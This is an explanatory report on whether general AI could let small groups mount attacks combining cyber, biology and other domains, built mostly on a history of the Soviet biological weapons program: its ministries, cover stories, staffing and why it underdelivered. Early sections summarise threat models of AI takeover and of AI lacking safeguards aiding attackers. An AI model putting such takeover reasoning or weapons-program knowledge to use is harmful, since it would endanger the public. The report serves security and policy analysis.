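# State offensive programs and the capacity to combine attacks across domains

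## What is a cross-domain attack, and why study states to understand it?

A cross-domain attack is one that depends on capabilities from two or more domains. A domain here is a field of capability with its own skills and tools, such as cyber, biology, armed force or human intelligence (information or access gained through people, such as a recruited insider). Burglars who bribe a guard and switch off the alarm over the internet have carried out a small cross-domain attack. Large ones have mostly come from states, since few other organisations employ hackers, spies, scientists and soldiers, as well as planners who can coordinate them in a single operation.

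If the worst attacks require combining many capabilities, who can combine them, and would general AI let more people do it? General AI means AI that works competently across many fields, unlike a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. With a general system, a small group might no longer need to recruit a chemist, a hacker and a manager to coordinate them. Or the group might get good advice on every part of its plan and still fail to make the parts fit together.

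Much defence planning assumes that complex work takes a large and varied staff. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons. It lists the need to coordinate "a great many diverse experts" among the principles on which the country built its system of scientific competition. It adds that some of these principles no longer hold and others will probably fall soon, but it doesn't say which. In November 2025 the paper reported no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but warned that this might reflect only the technology available at the time.

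Such a group lacks willing recruits as well as expertise. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay in favour of AI that stays a controllable tool, points out that a rich person with bad intentions could in principle hire a team of chemists today, but would have trouble finding them and persuading them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. An AI system without safeguards would not need persuading, which the essay says would put "high capability plus high loyalty" in the hands of a very broad range of people. On this view, AI would change a group's access to willing staff at least as much as its access to knowledge.

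### Would only general AI be able to defend?

The answer also bears on what kind of AI a society needs to protect itself. One argument is that only a general AI could guard against attacks from any combination of domains, because attackers choose which domain or domains to use and defenders don't learn the choice in advance. On this view, a narrow defensive tool monitors one domain, so it can miss an attack whose pieces look harmless one at a time.

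Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, propose a "single domain theorem", which holds that a defence fails if an attacker can win in just one domain that is enough for a takeover, however strong the defence is elsewhere. They are writing about AI systems powerful enough to seize control of the world, and they add that defensive AI is further handicapped because it has to obey the law, while an attacking system can hack, steal and manipulate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology for a similar reason, since that strategy would have to block every weapon of mass destruction.

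Neither work concludes that defence requires general AI. Otto and SammyDMartin recommend layers of imperfect defences, including separate ones for computer networks, disease and physical infrastructure, and some of these need no AI. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closer to the second half of the argument. It argues that no AI system weak enough to be safe by default could be strong enough to stop other people from building a dangerous one. This claim is about power rather than breadth, but MIRI also expects the best problem-solving methods to transfer easily between tasks, so power and breadth would tend to arrive together. *Keep The Future Human* argues the opposite side, that controllable tools, including AI that rewrites existing software into provably secure form, could protect much of society's "enormous attack surface" if governments funded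 the work on a large scale.

The single domain theorem poses a problem for anyone worried about combined attacks in particular. If one domain is enough, the attacker doesn't need to combine anything, and the defender should find the weakest domain and strengthen it. A general defence is worthwhile only if some attacks work in combination when each part alone would fail or cause no alarm. How common such attacks are and who can mount them are empirical questions, and most of the relevant history involves states.

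### Breadth, chaining and synchronisation

Military writers use "domain" more narrowly. NATO's definition of July 2022, as quoted in *Buzz Words about Doctrine*, is "a specified sphere of capabilities and activities" that forces can apply in the area where they plan and act. The alliance counts five domains: maritime, land, air, space and cyberspace. Even these have unclear boundaries. *Defining the ‘Domain’ in Multi-Domain*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, notes that joint doctrine doesn't define land, sea, air and space because everybody understands them, while cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum are hard to define. NATO's list leaves out biology and espionage. The wider sense works better for cross-domain attacks, because they are hard due to the different skills they require. A virologist and a recruiter of spies share neither training nor tools, even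 if both work on land.

An organisation has *breadth* if it has many capabilities. It can have breadth without ever carrying out a cross-domain attack. For example, a smuggling ring might employ a hacker who steals card numbers, a pilot who moves cargo and a forger who sells passports, none of whom ever needs the others.

*Chaining* means joining steps so that each one depends on the success of the one before it. Suppose thieves want a painting from a warehouse. A bribed clerk tells them which company services the alarms, a hacker steals the maintenance schedule from that company, and a burglar walks in while the alarms are off. If the clerk lied, the hacker steals the wrong company's schedule and the alarms are on when the burglar enters.

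*Synchronisation* means acting at the same moment. Suppose three pranksters agree to embarrass a mayor at noon. One defaces the town website, another unrolls a banner from the roof, and the third starts singing in the council chamber. Acting together increases the effect, and if one prank fails, the overall attack is weaker but the others can still go ahead. In a chain, a failed step stops everything after it, so every added link lowers the odds of success.

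*Integration* is the work of making separate capabilities serve one operation. It covers planning, staffing, handovers, timing and secrecy. In the warehouse theft, somebody had to realise that the clerk's gossip was useful to a hacker, pass it on in time, and keep the clerk's name from the burglar. An organisation that can do this reliably, rather than once by luck, has integrating capacity.

### A scale of attackers

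RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a scale for comparing attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to stop thieves from copying the files that hold an advanced AI system's abilities. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, reprints it. The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation.

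| Level | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, but no access to the target | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders |
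| OC4 | 100 people from a variety of professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

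OC3 and OC4 operations both have about $100,000 per person, so the step from crime syndicate to state service has little to do with paying people better. An OC4 operation has ten times as many people, with a wider mix of skills. The definition of OC3 includes only information security professionals, while OC4 adds people who recruit sources or carry out physical operations. OC4 also adds state resources, such as the ability to intercept communications and legal cover that frees government hackers from fear of the local police. OC5 adds access that took decades to develop. A terrorist group that suddenly received $10 million could not buy these things quickly, and perhaps not at all.

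States also reuse their tools and access. RAND warns against judging an attack by what it would cost from scratch, because a state that already has the tools and access spends far less on each further operation. The scale includes an estimate that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Integrating capacity refers to this kind of repetition.

The scale has limits for this report. RAND's researchers designed it for the theft of digital files, so it doesn't measure laboratories or weapons production. OC3 groups terrorist organisations with disgruntled employees because defending against them costs about the same, not because they are equally capable. The 2024 study also scored each method of attack separately, without assessing what RAND calls the ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together". Yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that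 real campaigns usually consist of several methods, "in sequence or in parallel". Only the sequences are strictly chains. The 20 experts they consulted also rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. A second domain may therefore be easy to add, but the scale doesn't directly measure the skill of combining it with the first.

### Tacit knowledge and compartmentalisation

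Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and contact with experts and find hard to write down. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) discuss operational tacit knowledge, which is knowing how to use a capability under real conditions, evade countermeasures and fit a new technology into existing tactics. They argue that people learn this in war zones and not from openly available AI. Their example is Mexican cartels, which made 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. As they acknowledge, the growth in attacks came before those reports, so the training may explain little of it. If the reports are right, though, some criminals value hands-on practice enough to travel to a war for it.

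Compartmentalisation means limiting each person to the secrets that their own task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting an AI company's know-how. They acknowledge that defending against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on staff travel and communication, which would reduce productivity. A secret weapons program faces the same trade-off, and compartmentalisation makes its parts harder to combine. The people who combine them need to know about each part, and every additional person with that overview could betray the whole program. Specialists who are kept apart also can't learn tacit skills from one another.

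### How much can outsiders know?

Much of the detailed early evidence on Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front, came from scientists who defected. Defectors' testimony is invaluable but hard to assess. In a compartmentalised program, they know their own part at first hand and the rest partly by hearsay, and they have some reason to make their knowledge sound important to a new host government.

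Leaked documents have a different weakness. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report, based on files leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The total indicates how busy the agencies were, but not how many of the operations worked or how many needed anything besides hacking.

Officials also disclose information about cyber operations, mostly when it serves their interests. A government that boasts of an operation has picked one that went well and decided which details to release. Claims about rivals call for the same caution. Christopher Wray, then head of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations. RAND reasonably uses both figures to convey the scale of state effort, but they measure only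 staff and spending, and a large program can achieve very little.

Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND infers that counting only detected operations underestimates how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are. Generous and colleagues are likewise not reassured by the absence of announced breakthroughs, since a country that had made one would try to hide it. Secrecy also hides failures. An operation that failed in planning leaves no victim to report it, and the agency responsible has every reason to keep quiet. The public record therefore probably makes state operations look both rarer and more reliable than they are, and outsiders have no good way to estimate the size of either error. Expert judgement has to fill the gap, but it is least reliable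 for OC4 and OC5, the levels that matter most. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do, but agreed much less about those two levels.

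## How was the Soviet biological weapons program organised?

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program of any state. By the late 1980s it was probably more than ten times the size of the American program that President Richard Nixon closed in 1969, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006). The Soviet program began in 1928, and historians divide it into two generations. In the first, scientists bred and selected germs found in nature. The second began around 1972 and added genetic engineering and a large civilian industry. For about 20 years, dozens of institutes under several ministries worked on one illegal project, and most of their staff didn't know its purpose.

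Nearly all the evidence comes from scientists on the civilian side. Nobody from the Defence Ministry has described the military side truthfully in public, so any organisation chart is missing much of the military side.

### A chemist and a general

In the late 1960s the military command considered closing the program because it produced so little, according to Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later held a senior post in Biopreparat (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

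Zilinskas credits two men with the revival. One of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was a gifted chemist and enthusiastic Party member who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. He was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Party's highest decision-making body. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the country had to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. He modelled it on a 1938 memorandum in which a physicist had urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons, and he asked for the same long commitment and lavish funding.

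This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. He had heard about the memorandum from friends but had not read it. University of Maryland slides on the program's history (2013) attribute a 1971 memorandum to four scientists, including Ovchinnikov, so the lobbying may have been a group effort.

The scientists mainly wanted money for biology. Ovchinnikov supposedly remarked that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists agreed that he had little interest in weapons and wanted political influence and funds to distribute to scientists he favoured. If they were right, the largest biological weapons program in history began partly as a way to finance molecular biology, before anyone had decided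 what the weapons were for.

General Yefim Smirnov did want the weapons. A military doctor, he had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War, and since the 1950s he had headed the 7th Directorate of the General Staff (the military's central planning body), which managed the first-generation program. He could use Ovchinnikov's science to answer colleagues who wanted to close the program. He probably also argued that the Americans had only pretended to stop and had moved their work into companies and universities, though Zilinskas infers this from the circumstances and has no record of Smirnov saying it. Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, so the claim would have been hard to refute inside the General Staff.

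A US deception operation in the late 1960s may have strengthened the argument for the Soviet program by falsely implying that the United States had a secret biological weapons program. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history, as summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It is unclear whether the deception had any effect. According to the University of Maryland slides, none of the available Politburo documents mention it and no informant had heard of it.

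The Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev left most military questions to the Defence Ministry, so Zilinskas concludes that the General Staff made the real decision. Brezhnev's approval still mattered, because officials carried out an edict without question once they heard that "there is an opinion" at the top. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Another in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which brought funding to civilian biologists as well.

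Sources disagree about the dates and about how keen the military was. In its *Russia Biological Overview*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonproliferation organisation, attributes Biopreparat's founding to a secret decree that Brezhnev issued in 1973. Decrees of January and June 1973 also legally established the 15th Directorate, which replaced Smirnov's 7th, although other accounts say Smirnov took charge of it about a year earlier. The dates are compatible if the leadership made the decision around 1971 and then took two years to complete the paperwork for the new organisations. The disagreement about the military's enthusiasm is harder to resolve. Zilinskas thinks there was probably no opposition within the General Staff, while the University of Maryland slides describe a Defence Ministry that was unenthusiastic and partly kept to its old methods.

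In April 1972, while this program was under way, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It ratified the treaty in 1975 and declared that it had nothing to destroy.

### Who contributed what

The 15th Directorate, which Smirnov ran until 1985, directed the program. Other organisations had their own ministers, budgets and official purposes, but followed the directorate's orders on weapons work. The table draws on Zilinskas, NTI and the University of Maryland slides.

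| Body | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Defence Ministry, 15th Directorate | Set the tasks, ran military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and an island test site, held the stockpiles |
| Military-Industrial Commission | Supervised every phase of weapons development, from constructing a facility to the finished weapon |
| Biopreparat | Research, development and reserve production behind a pharmaceutical front |
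| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against livestock and crops |
| Ministry of Health, including the anti-plague system | Defensive research, samples of germs, training, a cover story |
| Academy of Sciences | Molecular biology expertise, research at four main institutes, advice to the leadership |
| KGB, the security service | Secrecy, records and communications inside the institutes, plus a poisons program of its own |

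The Defence Ministry was Biopreparat's only customer and supplied many of its key people. Officially, Biopreparat belonged to the government directorate for the microbiological industry, which made products such as medicines and food supplements. Biopreparat's main research centres were at Obolensk near Moscow, which worked on bacteria, and Koltsovo in Siberia, which worked on viruses and was later named Vector. Others were in Leningrad and Lyubuchany, and a large production plant was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

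The Military-Industrial Commission did much of the work of integrating the program. Zilinskas suspects that it had little say in the original decision, since its usual ministries knew nothing about biotechnology, but he and Leitenberg judge its later role crucial to the program's survival. The University of Maryland slides suggest that the commission must have been involved from the start. A secret interagency council on molecular biology and genetics directed Biopreparat's research. Domaradskij chaired the council briefly, and Smirnov, the general who would receive the weapons, was a member from 1975.

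The Soviet government involved its health commissariat in offensive biological weapons work as early as 1928. Zilinskas knows of no other country that did so. Elsewhere, the armed forces ran such programs alone.

### The anti-plague system

The Health Ministry's most valuable asset was a network of doctors and field stations that watched for plague in wild rodents. *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2006) traces it to about a dozen facilities inherited from the Russian Empire. The first new Soviet institute, later known as Mikrob, opened in Saratov in 1918 and came to lead the system. By 1976 the system had six institutes, 27 regional stations and 54 field stations, and in the 1960s and 1970s it employed more than 14,000 people. Its staff travelled to remote outbreaks, trapped animals and handled dangerous germs, at first with almost no protection,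 and many of them died.

The anti-plague system had decades of tacit knowledge that the military lacked. Mikrob took on defensive work in the 1950s and other institutes followed in the 1960s, under the code name Problem 5. In the 1970s Mikrob and the institutes at Rostov and Volgograd took on offensive work too. An army general who had led the military institute at Kirov took over Mikrob and brought some of his associates, and army colonels headed the other two institutes. Only a small part of the system worked on weapons, but since all of it reported to the lead institutes, discoveries made anywhere could reach the military.

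According to Zilinskas, the anti-plague institutes trained military scientists, passed on handling methods and alerted Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry to especially dangerous strains. Their defensive research also gave Biopreparat an excuse for its secrecy. He considers their role in the offensive program minor, however.

Weapons work had its own channels for orders and money. An institute reported on public health to one part of the Health Ministry and on military tasks to another, the Second Directorate. Institutes with military tasks had larger staffs and newer equipment, so their directors had good reason to welcome the work.

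Agencies did not always cooperate. Two former anti-plague scientists recalled that KGB operatives broke into a Rostov researcher's office safe and took all his handwritten notes on plague genetics, even though the Defence Ministry could have asked the Health Ministry for them.

### From a task to a stockpile

The best-documented procedure is the one for Problem 5. The Defence Ministry decided what it needed and sent orders to the Health Ministry's Second Directorate. The directorate passed them to a commission at the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, which chose the laboratories. When a laboratory finished, one of three lead institutes reviewed the draft report and returned it for revision. The final version went through the Health Ministry to the military. If the reviewers found serious faults, the laboratory had to repeat the work or explain why it couldn't be done.

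Each task had an innocuous name. "Lamp" was a search for a new antibiotic, and if several laboratories shared it, they worked on Lamp-1, Lamp-2 and so on. Every microorganism had a code number. Most of the scientists had never heard of Problem 5, so institute directors sometimes spent hours translating a secret order into language they could give to uncleared staff, and then more time translating the results back into code. Compartmentalisation added work to every handover and required directors who understood both the science and the code.

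One offensive project shows how institutes divided the research. From 1983 to 1990, the Volgograd institute worked with two Biopreparat institutes, at Lyubuchany and Obolensk, on two animal diseases that can also infect people. Volgograd had an unusually large collection of the bacteria that cause these diseases and knew how to grow them. Lyubuchany studied the immune response, partly together with Obolensk, and Obolensk developed the weapon strains and began pilot production. The project involved two ministries and institutes in three cities, but all the participants were microbiologists or worked closely with them.

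The military took over for the later stages. It tested weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. If the work succeeded, it produced a "recipe", the program's term for the written procedures for developing, testing and producing one agent. The armed forces could then formally accept the weapon. According to a 1990 memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev, quoted in the University of Maryland slides, the program had 12 recipes in 1985 and the means of using them. Each weapon also needed a munition, and the Soviets appear to have adapted at least one from an American design in declassified US documents.

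In peacetime, Defence Ministry plants did most of the production. Biopreparat maintained reserve plants that could start up if war threatened, and its Stepnogorsk plant took over production from the military site at Sverdlovsk after an accidental release of anthrax there in 1979. Each step from task to stockpile depended on the one before, so the test site had to wait for the laboratories to deliver, and the factories could not start production until a test succeeded. However, the program had years in which to repeat a failed step, which an attacker in the middle of an operation seldom has the chance to do.

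### Ferment and Ekology

The program had two main branches, both directed by the 15th Directorate. Ferment covered weapons against people and included most of Biopreparat's secret work. Ekology covered weapons against animals and plants and belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture. The ministry ran veterinary institutes at Vladimir and Pokrov, plant disease institutes at Golitsino and Tashkent, and another centre at Otar in Kazakhstan. The split followed existing expertise, since the ministry already employed vets and crop scientists.

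Sources disagree about who ran Flute, a smaller effort that sought substances for assassinations. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999) assigns it to the KGB. NTI describes it as a secret network of Health Ministry institutes that worked for the KGB. The University of Maryland slides also place Flute in the Health Ministry, and list a separate KGB poisons program called Fetish. These accounts may all describe the same arrangement, with the ministry as supplier and the KGB as client.

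### How many people?

The most quoted headcount comes from Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 until 1992, the year he defected to the United States. Issues in Science and Technology and NTI give these figures:

| | Alibek | NTI |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | About 70,000 | About 65,000 |
| Biopreparat | About 40,000 | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Scientists and engineers within Biopreparat | About 9,000 | About 9,000 |
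| Defence Ministry | About 15,000 at five institutes | About 15,000 in at least a dozen installations |
| Ministry of Agriculture | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |

The staffing estimates probably aren't independent of each other. Alibek's figures for the three largest employers add up to 65,000, which is NTI's total, and NTI acknowledges that much of what outsiders know came from his debriefing. His own total is only about 5,000 higher, and that difference has to cover the Health Ministry, the Academy and everyone else. The anti-plague system alone still had about 10,000 employees in 1991, so he can't have counted all of it.

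The number of sites is uncertain too. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek mentions more than 40 Biopreparat sites. The University of Maryland slides list five main facilities and 40 others, while NTI counts about 38 in 1990 and adds that some did no weapons work. In 2006 Zilinskas called the military part of the program the larger one. That is hard to reconcile with staff figures of 15,000 for the military and 40,000 for Biopreparat, unless he meant something other than headcount.

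These figures count everyone on the payroll, including plumbers, guards and people who made ordinary medicines. Even so, they far exceed the highest level on RAND's scale, OC5, which assumes about 1,000 people for a single operation. The Soviet program was a permanent industry, and the 9,000 scientists and engineers at Biopreparat alone were nine times that number.

### Cover stories and clearances

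Biopreparat hid its purpose behind layers of cover stories, which insiders called legends. According to the University of Maryland slides, the open legend presented an institute as a civilian laboratory, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian. An official who asked why such a place needed armed guards might be told the closed legend, that it did secret defensive research. Only staff with "F clearance" learned that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance.

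That figure counts only the people whom the authorities told, and many others must have guessed. Domaradskij joked that only someone very naive could fail to understand what the work was for. Two KGB departments in each institute controlled documents and communications, and KGB officers claimed in briefings that the Americans were doing the same thing. Military scientists knew about the treaty and were told that their duty was to defend the motherland. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them the treaty existed.

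F clearance did not give access to war plans. Zilinskas found that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the high command made decisions or intended to use what they produced. The people best placed to say what a weapon could do were therefore cut off from those who would have had to plan its use.

Secrecy also divided the leadership. According to the University of Maryland slides, only four people knew everything in 1990: Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo. But Gorbachev may not have known everything. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes a translation of the memorandum that Zaikov wrote to him that May, after Britain and the United States had protested. Hoffman considers it so selective that it shows officials lying to their own president.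 In January, the Foreign Ministry had sent 15 people a mild proposal for more openness. The Defence Ministry objected, the Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording within a week, and two Central Committee staff members complained that the diplomat responsible had no right to disclose such information.

### Many ministries, one weapon class

The program involved at least three ministries, the Academy and the KGB, but its breadth is easy to overstate because most of them contributed some form of biology. Scientists moved between the military and anti-plague institutes and could use their skills in both. The Soviet state integrated a very large organisation over two decades, but within a single hierarchy, for a single customer, and mostly in one domain.

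Other domains supported the biological program. The KGB's security work hid it but was not part of any attack. Agents also obtained or copied foreign material, and the antibiotic project had samples from around the world that the state had "somehow" procured. If Flute supplied KGB assassins, as seems likely, it combined biology with covert operations, though on a tiny scale. Combining biological weapons with armed force would have mattered most, but outsiders know least about it.

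### How would the weapons have fitted into a war?

It is fairly certain that the Defence Ministry held stockpiles, would have been responsible for using them, and had bombs and spray tanks for aircraft, including medium-range bombers. It apparently had no biological weapon for short-range battlefield use. Reserve factories imply that somebody expected to need large quantities. According to FAS, Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that, contrary to a persistent claim, the Soviet Union never completed or tested a system for delivering biological weapons on the SS-18 intercontinental missile.

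Accounts of how the Soviet Union planned to use biological weapons are mostly conjecture. According to NTI, Soviet doctrine was that in a total war the armed forces would strike some enemy cities with nuclear weapons, some with biological weapons and some with both. In a more limited war, they would hit military targets 100 to 150 kilometres behind the front. Zilinskas is more cautious. He relies on former scientists, whose opinions he calls educated conjecture because they had picked up what they knew from military colleagues. They told him that the General Staff planned for five types of war, from an immediate all-out nuclear exchange to a local conventional conflict, and he worked out where biological weapons might have been useful in each. In the two all-out nuclear wars, the Soviet Union could have used them against survivors. In a war with restricted nuclear use, they might have disabled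 ports and airfields without destroying them. In purely conventional wars, they would probably have stayed in storage unless the Soviet side was losing.

The target is also uncertain. A significant share of the scientists named China, whose population they thought the Soviet army could not match. The University of Maryland slides suggest Europe if the target was neither China nor the United States. An attack on American survivors of a nuclear war best fits the original sales pitch, but it required delivering the weapons across an ocean, and the known aircraft had only medium range.

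One piece of evidence suggests that the joint planning was thin. After the Cold War, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about strategy from 1965 to 1985. About 90 percent of what they learned concerned nuclear weapons, and most of the rest concerned chemical and conventional ones. The words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two volumes of results. Zilinskas attributes this absence mainly to compartmentalisation, since very few officers knew that the program existed, and some of those who did may have held back. Officers who didn't know about the weapons couldn't have included them in war plans, so either a small cleared group did the planning separately, or the Soviet Union built the factories without ever settling how its armed forces would use the weapons. The archives that could show which happened are still closed.

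## Why did large weapons programs deliver less than their resources promised?

The Soviet biological weapons program ran for about 60 years and cost an estimated $35 billion. The American one cost about $700 million over 27 years. Both produced working weapons, but neither satisfied its armed forces, and smaller state programs did much worse. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) argues that access to germs, equipment and scientific papers explains little of these results, since the large programs had plenty of all three. They had more trouble building practical skill and getting it to the people who needed it.

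Her evidence comes largely from interviews with people who worked in the two big programs, from technicians to managers. Such witnesses are scarce on the Soviet side. According to FAS, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed only about a dozen of the program's former scientists in roughly ten years, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose anything about the offensive work. People whose projects fell short also have a reason to blame management. But *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, also concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to make a militarily useful weapon.

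In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, hosted by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) praised Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but questioned parts of its argument, and she replied.

### Why written instructions weren't enough

Living organisms change, and they react to small differences in handling, so work with them depends heavily on tacit knowledge. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) gives a civilian example from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory. An expert and a colleague sat side by side and transplanted bacterial DNA with the same reagents. The expert got 2,000 successful transplants, while the colleague, who tried to copy the expert's technique exactly, got 20. Transplants had failed routinely for two years before the team solved the problem, and the team's published article covered the difficulty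 in two sentences.

Experts can overlook their own tacit knowledge. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, at each stage he named something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind.

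Even good scientists needed years to learn weapons work. Vector, the Siberian virus institute, started with leading virologists from nearby Novosibirsk, but they needed about five years of practice, even with weapons scientists from another institute training them. Veterans of the American program recalled needing about two decades, since they had no predecessors to learn from. Both figures are recollections of when people began to feel competent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that experienced teachers saved a lot of time.

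Each specialist understands one part of a complex weapon, but some knowledge exists only in how the specialists work together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this communal knowledge, and a team that breaks up can lose it even if all its documents survive.

### How an organisation spreads skill or blocks it

She divides the influences on a program into internal and external factors. The internal factors are structure, management style and social setting.

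The way a program is organized determines which of its staff meet. Suppose one team has developed a strain in the laboratory and another keeps failing to grow it in larger batches. If the teams share a site, the researchers can come and watch, and may notice a step they never thought to write down. If the teams work in different cities and aren't allowed to talk, the production engineers have only the written procedure and must rediscover the missing skill by trial and error. Each increase in scale can bring new problems, so the teams may need to consult each other many times.

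Managers who treat a failed experiment as useful information hear about problems early. If they punish failure, staff stay silent or invent results, and the next team builds on the false results.

The social setting includes trust and a shared technical language. Biologists and explosives engineers describe the same problem differently, and people work harder to help colleagues they know. Scientists also persist longer when they believe a result is possible. During the Cold War, Western researchers suspected their Soviet counterparts of fabricating some unusually high measurements of sapphire quality. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Russian visitor showed British colleagues the technique, and they matched the results after about a year of practice, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea.

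The outside factors can help or hurt too:

- **Political priority** brings money and lets teams stay together long enough to learn. But leaders who care about a program also interfere in it, set impossible deadlines and appoint their favourites.
- **Foreign help** saves time only if the recipient has people who can use it. Libya bought centrifuges for enriching uranium, but left them in their delivery crates because nobody there knew how to operate them.
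- **Resources** pay for equipment and for repeated attempts. Shortages and interrupted funding stop people practising, and unused skill fades.
- **Secrecy** limits who may talk, whom managers can hire and which outsiders they can consult, so it makes most of the other problems worse.

### The Soviet program had experts who couldn't talk to each other

Soviet planners strongly emphasized following correct procedure, and scientists who fell behind risked punishment. Some faked results, and others carried out orders they knew would not work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review by the biosecurity scientist Kavita Berger. The KGB, the Communist Party and the trade unions, which represented the state rather than the workers, all had people in every facility.

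The authorities also avoided direct links between institutes, which slowed every transfer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye report that moving the anthrax and smallpox weapons from the laboratory to large-scale production took about five years. It also required large teams, including the designers of the original strains, because the paperwork could not replace them. Developing one antibiotic-resistant strain took teams at three institutes 20 years.

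Nolan (2015), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, notes that officials sometimes let scientists communicate more openly when they wanted a particular innovation or more output, and that success rates then rose. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, since the country and its scientists stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, because a project that officials wanted urgently probably also got more money and attention. Individual managers also made a difference. One director said that he had kept political pressure away from his laboratories and encouraged his staff to solve problems together and talk to foreign scientists. But the program had no good way to spread these methods to other facilities.

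The program turned several natural agents into weapons, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, its work on genetically engineered agents never got beyond the exploratory stage.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

The program's most famous accident involved a much simpler handover. At the military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines then ran as usual for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, and anthrax drifted to a ceramics factory and a nearby town. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the release to a miscommunication about the filter, which had been taken out for cleaning. If that is right, a one-sentence note that anybody could have written would have prevented the accident, and tacit knowledge played no part in it.

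Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The cover-up protected the program, but it also destroyed information that doctors and safety engineers could have learned from.

The move to Stepnogorsk that followed was slow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the production process was not complete until the early 1980s, and large-scale testing of the weapon did not begin until the late 1980s.

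### The American program had good laboratories and no sponsor

According to Nolan, the American program classified too much in its early years and suffered from problems like those of the Soviet program. Later, American weapons scientists could talk to one another, to universities and companies, and to allied governments, and the laboratories worked well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley subtitles her chapter on the American program "scientific progress, operational failure".

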